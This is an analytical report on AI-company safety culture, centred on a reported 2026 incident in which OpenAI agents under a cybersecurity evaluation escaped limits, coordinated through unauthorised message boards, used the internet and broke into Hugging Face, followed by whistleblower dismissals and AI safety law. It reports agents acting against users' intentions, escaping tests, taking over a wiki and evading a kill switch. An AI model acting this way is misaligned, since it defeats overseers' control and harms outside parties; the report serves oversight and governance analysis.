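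The more serious restriction was that the outside researchers were limited to seven agreed questions, all about the models and the test. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope, so the researchers had no mandate to examine the decision of 27 June, although it fell within their dates. The observation in late May was outside both their scope and their dates. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. Their work provides detailed evidence about the agents but very limited evidence about the staff.

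The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. More may emerge from other sources. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had helped investigate the incident.

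### Which rules applied

The experts who told Fortune that OpenAI's own policy might already have required a pause were referring to the Preparedness Framework. But the framework was of little use to the on-call staff answering an alert on 27 June, because it covers how to respond to a test's results, not what to do when the test itself is going wrong.

The AI Safety Incident Response Plan, an internal document, probably came closer. OpenAI mentions in the technical report that the plan already existed, but does not quote it. The company writes that agents' behaviour can take new forms that don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it promises to define which behaviours staff must escalate. This promise suggests that the plan did not already define them clearly.

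| Date | Decision | Nearest written rule | Did staff break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw forbidden messages and internet use, and incident leaders did not learn of the messages | Incident response plan | Unknown, because the plan's text is not public |
| 27 June | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required | Incident response plan | Unknown, for the same reason |
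| 5–6 July | Responders repaired the service and told its supplier about the flaw | Ordinary security procedure | No sign of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI approved a restart | None that OpenAI cites | Cannot be judged |
| 19–21 July | Staff stopped the evaluations, informed Hugging Face and told the public | Incident response plan | No sign of it |

The agents clearly broke limits that OpenAI had set for them, but those limits did not cover what an employee should do after seeing an agent exceed them. Legal duties were also uncertain. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, European rules on reporting incidents may not apply to the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI used it only internally.

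There is no public proof that any employee broke a written rule. This is hardly reassuring, since it means agents could escape from a test twice while staff did everything OpenAI had told them to do.

### Why nobody stopped the tests earlier

One explanation is that no rule covered the case. OpenAI's planned additions to its response plan only partly support this, because staff did not need a new rule to stop a test. The on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation on 27 June, so they evidently knew it was possible. OpenAI paused several evaluations while it made repairs in early July.

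*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes another model that OpenAI had halted. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When OpenAI let some staff use it, it did unwanted things that earlier tests had missed. The company withdrew it, studied what had happened and added new evaluations before restoring limited access. OpenAI credits the limits and monitoring it had placed on the model's use.

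That model's users were doing ordinary work, so an unauthorised action stood out. In the cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software and had switched off some safeguards to see how well they could do it. Staff expected hacking, and they had no definition of which hacking was a reason to stop.

Another explanation is that a suitable rule existed and the people on call didn't know it. Public evidence can't settle this, because OpenAI has not released the plan or said what training the on-call staff had. OpenAI promises to strengthen both the plan "and how we put it into practice", which may mean that staff had not learned or used the plan well, but the wording is too vague to confirm this.

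The people who could best interpret the agents' behaviour may not have heard about it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers who were running the evaluation. The alert on 27 June came from a security tool, and security responders are trained to ask whether an intruder has got in. Tracing strange activity to one of the company's own tests would usually reassure them, because it means there is no intruder. A researcher who studies how models misbehave might have found the same discovery alarming.

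The signs may also have come to seem ordinary. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. That month, METR published a study of agents at four companies, including OpenAI, that documented 44 incidents in which they deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder notes that some of these agents had escaped test environments. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

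The evidence shows that escapes were common, but it is much weaker on whether the on-call staff knew this when the alert came on 27 June. Someone who had seen a dozen harmless escapes could easily have treated the alert as one more. But the researchers spoke to METR after the attack, when they had been searching old records for this behaviour, so they may not have learned until August what the models had been doing in May.

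Structural secrecy, which kept NASA's senior reviewers from seeing how serious the shuttle's O-ring problem was, fits the events of 5 and 6 July better than familiarity does. The leaders could not have grown used to messages they had never heard of. Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders handling the outage did not know it existed. They saw a broken service with a security hole, and they fixed the hole. If they had known that agents had been passing messages for weeks, they would have had reason to ask why the agents kept looking for holes, which they could not learn by repairing the service.

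The most likely explanation, on the evidence so far, is a combination of these. There was no clear rule that the agents' messages were a reason to stop, so the on-call staff used their own judgement, and what they saw looked normal for a hacking test. They didn't think it was serious, so they had no reason to make sure their leaders heard about it.

One warning did reach OpenAI's executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who had emailed executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the Times saw the messages.

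They could not have warned about message boards that did not exist yet, but OpenAI already had AI systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. If the Times is right, the leaders were unaware in July partly because executives had chosen, in the spring or earlier, to put the release date ahead of better monitoring.

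### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model of roughly this capability or higher uses tools in training or evaluation. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did to a previous one. A different tool had alerted them on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue.

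OpenAI's changes to its response plan are meant to ensure that warning signs reach those in charge. The company is writing severity levels that will set out which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. The list of warning signs includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen by the end of June. OpenAI will also name the teams that must take part in a response and settle who has the authority to pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. On 27 June the on-call staff gave advice, but it is unclear who had the authority to decide.

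The most concrete change is a 30-minute deadline for assessing the most serious alerts, which now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish in that time that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, an evaluation stops unless someone can make a case for continuing it, whereas in June someone had to make a case for stopping it. This change matters most when nobody is sure what is happening, which is common half an hour after an alert.

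Suppose OpenAI gets 100 serious alerts, of which five are real. Within 30 minutes, staff prove that 60 are false and recognise two as real, but they are still unsure about the other 38, which include three real ones. If they let the uncertain runs continue, they stop only two of the five dangerous runs. Pausing the uncertain runs would stop all five but also interrupt 35 harmless ones. Preventing three incidents like this one is probably worth delaying 35 tests by a few hours.

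But those 35 interruptions will annoy colleagues with deadlines, and the easiest way to avoid them is to declare alerts false more readily. Staff may also disagree about what "false" means. The alert on 27 June was accurate, since something strange was happening, but staff could still have called it a false alarm because the activity came from a test. The severity levels will have to rule out that interpretation, or the new rule could lead to the same decision as before.

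The deadline would have helped less with the other missed chances. It applies only after staff receive a page, and in late May a team noticed the behaviour for itself. OpenAI says the new protocol will also cover what employees notice, but gives no time limit for those cases. OpenAI has also promised to clarify who can approve a restart, but has not said what that person must establish first. Someone who checked only whether the known hole was closed would have approved the 7 July restart. In the weeks after the attack, OpenAI was stricter. It kept the evaluation disabled and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests to resume.

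Much of this was unfinished when OpenAI announced it in August. The company was still developing the severity levels, the tools for halting every test of a given kind, and a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page. Staff can't reliably pause a model without such tools. OpenAI's teams reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned that autumn, has cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

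## OpenAI in autumn 2026: dismissals, a resignation and the rules on raising concerns

The two OpenAI employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face incident told a newspaper about it only anonymously, even though OpenAI had a written policy promising to protect staff who raised safety concerns. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and the man who had led the writing of its safety reports resigned and publicly criticised the company. These events let us compare what OpenAI's rules allow staff to say with what staff think is safe to say.

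### From exit agreements to a policy

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Vested equity is shares an employee has already earned, so anyone who refused to sign gave up pay for work they had done. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who resigned that April, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future, according to Transformer. The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the requirement.

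In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, about the company's nondisclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up any reward for whistleblowing and tell the company if they contacted regulators (Nicodemus, 2024).

Between these two episodes, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside their companies and with the public without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism, to support a culture of open debate, and to provide an anonymous way to raise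 concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Their boldest request was that companies not punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That October it published its internal policy on raising concerns. It was the first leading AI developer to do so, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies.

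In that first version, OpenAI (2024) promised not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded. The version of 12 January 2026 is 13 pages, up from three in 2024. OpenAI (2026) defines retaliation broadly, to include isolating someone as well as dismissing them. Staff can go to a manager or the Compliance team, or use an anonymous line. They may also report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first, which addresses one of the complaints from 2024.

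The policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. A report of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, can lead to an investigation. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The policy's first example of a safety concern is noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. An employee who reports that a launch broke the framework may therefore learn only that the right executives approved it, unless she has reason to think someone broke the framework deliberately or broke the law.

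The outside authorities OpenAI says staff can always approach are all government bodies. They do not include independent evaluators such as METR, although the Right to Warn letter had asked for a route to an independent organisation. Employees have a written promise of protection if they take a concern to California's attorney general, but if they take it to METR, whose staff would probably understand it better, they depend on whatever permission OpenAI has given. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that staff still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

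AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. But it found no appeals process and nothing to make the promise against retaliation enforceable beyond existing law. It also cited research showing that people who reported internally account for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably tell their employer first, so that figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous. If 95% of whistleblowers reported internally and made up 90% of the cases, they would face about half the risk of those who didn't.

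### Three dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-written by Wang and others, which argued that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work. The Wall Street Journal's account of the dismissals, which appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, begins with this issue.

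In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of this reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Greenblatt was working on for METR. The two communicated on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

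On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security investigators called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date of the dismissals as 1 October.

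OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a note of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had made public. They said OpenAI was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also praised the three researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and agreed with them that it must remain possible to monitor models. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work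 with an outside evaluator.

In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, the researchers wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. They said that OpenAI had until then encouraged staff to disagree openly and consult independent safety organisations, and that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They denied leaking anything to The Information, and Greenblatt also denied being its source. All three say that OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had allegedly mishandled.

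| | What OpenAI gave as the reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, and removed sensitive details first | The mishandling went beyond work with an evaluator |
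| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

Korbak believes the real reason he was fired was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, as he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni sounded less certain, saying that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

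### A written rule and a tolerated practice

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct, but Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If his colleagues and managers used them freely, the written rule was a poor guide to what OpenAI would punish. In Argyris and Schön's terms, the company's theory-in-use would have allowed a practice that its espoused theory forbade.

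When nearly everyone breaks a rule, a company can use it to dismiss almost anyone, so a breach doesn't explain why the company chose a particular person. The best way to find out is to compare people who did the same thing. Suppose 40 employees had exchanged disappearing messages with outsiders and OpenAI had dismissed only the three who argued most loudly for outside scrutiny. The rule would then look like a pretext. If OpenAI had dismissed everyone it caught, or if the three had also passed on something secret, the rule would look like the real reason. OpenAI's investigators also questioned other staff, so the company could make this comparison, but outsiders can't.

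OpenAI may also have had innocent reasons to start enforcing old rules. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that staff had long complained that too many people could see the company's technical secrets. In August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. In October federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A company in this position has good reason to become stricter, but it would be harsh to dismiss employees for breaking a stricter standard that no one had told them about.

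The Free Press Journal compares the case with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Staff who remembered his dismissal would have known that sharing documents outside the company could be risky, even with the secrets removed. But OpenAI had since asked Korbak to work with outside investigators, so he had better reason than Aschenbrenner to think such contact was acceptable.

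Besides protecting secrets, the rule against unapproved channels helps OpenAI keep records that a legal case may require. OpenAI lists using such channels beside failing to keep those records, and several states had asked the company to preserve documents after the Hugging Face incident. Messages that delete themselves could cause problems with those requests even if they contained nothing secret. They also remove the best evidence that OpenAI could use to prove an employee leaked something, or that the employee could use to prove he didn't.

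Outsiders can't check what the three shared, what OpenAI's detailed rules on sensitive information required, or how it treated others who broke them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked about much of this in a letter of 29 October. They asked what each researcher had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and they requested answers by 13 November. They also noted that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about monitoring. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

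### The man who wrote the safety reports

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years there. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models, according to the Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

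Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. He thought this approach began with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted by Mint. A company that learns by trial and error is bound to have some failures, which may be acceptable if it can undo the damage, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that flattered users. But nobody could withdraw an AI system that had permanently escaped human control.

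According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson argued that AI companies build in far less redundancy than the nuclear and aviation industries, even though a permanent loss of control would do more harm than a meltdown. He wrote that no colleague he had met at OpenAI had worked in aviation safety or nuclear operations, and he wanted AI companies to rely more on expertise from those fields. Before anyone built much more capable models, he also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

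Aviation and nuclear power also learned much of what they know from accidents. Experience doesn't guarantee safety either. NASA had a great deal of it and still lost two shuttles. But AI companies can use what those industries learned without repeating their disasters. Robinson's remark about his colleagues is also useful because OpenAI could easily answer it. If the company employs people with these backgrounds, it could say how many and what authority they have.

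OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was working with more external evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI did pause its most capable models in 2026, but it did so after a series of incidents, which is the pattern Robinson objected to.

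His criticism concerns means-ends decoupling more than policy-practice decoupling. He argued that a company could complete every test in the framework and still be careless, an argument that doesn't depend on staff having skipped any. He knew the framework and used it for years, but he stopped believing that the company's approach was careful enough. His judgement carries more weight than most employees' would because he helped write the framework, but it is still one person's judgement.

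### Leaving, complaining and keeping quiet

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the kind of choice Robinson faced. Members of a declining organisation can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it by complaining ("voice"). Loyalty makes them more willing to try voice before they leave. He argued that easy exit can make an organisation worse, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, tend to leave first.

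According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but considered it next to impossible at a company moving so fast. His departure gave the public a detailed criticism but left OpenAI with one fewer internal critic. Each such exit makes it harder for remaining staff to raise concerns, because they have fewer allies in the next argument about a launch.

Hirschman also saw that people can leave an organisation and still be affected by what it does. A customer who dislikes a restaurant can eat elsewhere and forget about it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company is still exposed to whatever it builds. Hirschman thought that people with this reason to keep caring about an organisation would often resign in protest and fight from outside. Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, staff who left and then criticised the company couldn't keep their equity.

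Public resignations, from Jan Leike's in 2024 to Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in 2026, show that some well-informed people lost confidence in their employers, but not how many others agreed. Those who stay may be satisfied, or they may want to keep their influence, friends or unvested shares, so their silence is weak evidence of approval. A resignation is most useful for the specific facts it brings out, because other people can check them whatever they think of the person's motives.

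### When fear reduces the evidence of fear

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He was passing on what others had told him, and he was in a dispute with the company. But if he was right, few employees would be willing to give reporters first-hand accounts.

This makes the claim difficult to test. If complaints and silence are both taken as signs that staff are afraid, neither can count against the claim. Testing it requires a measure that would give a different result if staff felt safe.

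The number of internal reports can be a misleading measure. In a 1996 study of eight hospital nursing units, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected better-led units to have fewer medication errors, but they had recorded more. She concluded that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The sample was small, but the explanation is plausible. In 1999 she developed the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior. Among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work.

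Suppose 100 employees at an AI company have a serious worry, and 20 of them report it. After some dismissals, 200 have a serious worry, but only 10 dare to report it. An executive who saw only the number of reports might conclude that the dismissals had made employees less worried.

It is also normal for some employees to keep quiet about their concerns. For a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees in various industries, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. Finding some frightened staff at OpenAI would therefore not show that the dismissals had frightened them. A researcher would also need to know how many staff were frightened in September, or how many are at a similar company.

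People also keep quiet because they think speaking up is useless. The OpenAI staff who had warned about security over several years took their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors, according to NDTV. A rule against retaliation doesn't help people who have reached that conclusion. They need to see that a warning has changed something, and the recent work on security may help if OpenAI tells them that their complaints contributed to it.

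An anonymous survey by an outside organisation could measure both fear and futility. AIWI has invited staff at six AI companies, including OpenAI, to take one, and plans to publish a report. To keep out impostors without asking for names, the survey includes questions that only staff at these companies could easily answer. But the staff who are most afraid may still not trust the survey.

Survey researchers have a method for such cases called randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In a simple version, each person privately flips a coin before answering a question such as "Have you kept quiet about a safety concern because you feared for your job?" Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell what a particular yes means, but if 65% of all answers are yes, the share who have kept quiet is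 about

(0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 30%.

The coin makes the estimate less precise, but with 400 randomly chosen respondents it would usually be within about ten percentage points of the true figure. That would be precise enough to detect a large change if someone repeated the survey after a dismissal.

The evaluators who began working with OpenAI in November could learn from conversations with staff whether they are afraid to speak up, but their terms limit what they can report. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research's agreement bars it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumours, but it is hard to establish that employees feel unsafe speaking up except by asking them. None of the four evaluators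 is assessing whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access, and Wang has said she worries that staff will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is really going on.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic adopted one that autumn when it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees'. According to the Journal, Anthropic said employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. That leaves employees much less to guess about. But the three researchers at OpenAI were most worried about the design of future models, so even under Anthropic's rule they would have needed special permission to discuss it with METR.

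## Laws that ask whether a framework is followed

Until 2026, an American AI company could probably break the promises in its own safety framework without breaking the law. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It also gives some of their staff legal protection if they report a breach. A European code also covers the culture in which staff judge risks.

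### California's duty to comply

SB 53 applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the law's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, such as its thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its internal practices for making sure that staff carry it out.

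California's law makes each company's own choices binding but does not set thresholds itself. It therefore addresses policy-practice decoupling, but it does little about means-ends decoupling because a company that fully follows a weak framework still complies.

Companies also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and in good faith. That exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework could still be liable for failing to follow it.

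Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the law fully covers. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025.

Suppose a company expects a delayed launch to cost $50 million, and sees a one in ten chance of a $1 million fine if it launches on time. The expected fine is $100,000, a five-hundredth of the cost of waiting. Executives who cared only about money would launch. The legal duty may still matter inside the company, because "this would be illegal" is a stronger argument in a launch meeting than "this would break our policy". AI ethics staff had already found that colleagues listened when they presented ethics as preparation for regulation.

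An earlier version of the bill would have required outside auditors to check every year, starting in 2030, whether companies followed their own protocols, according to another California Assembly analysis. The final law has no such requirement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the campaign group ARI, argues that enforcement must therefore rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

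The law's special whistleblower protections cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has created a specific danger of catastrophe or has violated the law. Since failing to follow the framework is a violation, an evaluator can report a skipped test without having to show that it endangered anyone.

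If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule would help in disputes like the one over OpenAI's three safety researchers, where the two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. But METR and other independent evaluators are not on the list of people staff can report to. Contractors are not covered, and an ordinary engineer who notices something odd has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

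Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. The monthly updates could matter to employees who keep quiet because they think nothing will happen.

California appears not to have penalised anyone under the law yet. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still treated basic questions as open, including how detailed a framework should be. From January 2027 the attorney general must produce an annual anonymised report on what whistleblowers have told the state.

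The law's rules on reporting incidents are narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can count only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, may therefore fall outside the definition. A few weeks after disclosing that break-in, OpenAI called for an amendment that would require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

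### Europe's healthy risk culture

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to implementing a framework, assigning responsibility for risks, providing resources and promoting a "healthy risk culture".

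The Code's commitment on resources includes computing power. Under such a rule, OpenAI's directors would have had to monitor whether the Superalignment team had enough chips for its work, though the Code requires only "appropriate" resources and sets no amount.

A company can be presumed to comply with the Code's rules on responsibility if it adopts an arrangement the Code describes. One condition is that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Jared Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its Responsible Scaling Officer. A company that combined those roles would probably have to justify doing so in some other way.

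The Code gives seven examples of indicators for culture. They include leaders "clearly communicating the Signatory's Framework to staff", incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and reporting channels that staff use and managers act on. Another is anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so, and "understand the Signatory's Framework".

The Code comes unusually close to a legal test of uptake, but the test is weak. Its indicators are only examples, so a company can point to others and never run a survey. The Code sets no pass mark, and even a perfect score would show only what staff know, not what they use or believe. A favourable survey is also limited evidence of safety, as the blowout at Snorre A showed.

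### Two older tests of corporate culture

Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors use a company's culture as evidence against it. Many offences require intention, knowledge or recklessness, which are hard to attribute to a company. Under section 12.3, prosecutors can attribute them by proving that the company authorised or permitted the offence. Ways to prove this include showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to create a culture that required compliance.

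Suppose that an employee commits a crime by knowingly giving a regulator false test results, and the company produces a policy that forbids it. Under a rule like Australia's, prosecutors could answer that managers had praised staff for similar reports. Under the Code, an employee's reasonable expectation that a senior manager would permit the offence can also help convict the company, despite the written policy.

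Section 12.3 only helps to prove existing offences, so it does not make breaking a safety framework a crime. Prosecutors have seldom used it. Culture is difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt, and a prosecutor who infers it from the offence itself risks the same circular reasoning as some accident investigators.

When US Justice Department prosecutors investigate a company, they ask whether its compliance programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The department sets out these questions in its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, first published in 2017 and revised in 2024. The answers can affect whether prosecutors bring charges, how large a fine they seek and whether they insist on an outside monitor.

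Some of the guidance's more detailed questions would suit an AI developer well. Prosecutors ask whether the company has stopped or changed a deal because of compliance concerns, and whether it checks that staff know about its hotline and feel comfortable using it. For a safety framework, the equivalent of a stopped deal would be a launch that the company delayed because of a test result. Prosecutors can demand the records that would prove such a delay, but they usually ask only after they suspect a crime, and the public rarely sees their full assessment.

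| Legal test | What officials examine | Which part of uptake it reaches | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whether the company followed its framework | Use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Code | Responsibilities, resources and signs of a healthy risk culture | Mainly knowledge | A weaker case that the company complies with the AI Act |
| Australian Criminal Code, section 12.3 | Whether the culture tolerated or led to an offence | Use, and what staff believed managers would permit | Criminal liability for that offence |
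| US Justice Department guidance | Whether a compliance programme works in practice | Knowledge, use and some beliefs | Effects on charges, fines and monitoring |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a clause

These tests are harder to apply when people disagree about what a policy requires. Such a dispute arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework.

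Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. These safeguards guard against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research. OpenAI had put separate safeguards in place against people misusing the model for cyberattacks.

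OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring these safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it meant they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

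Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

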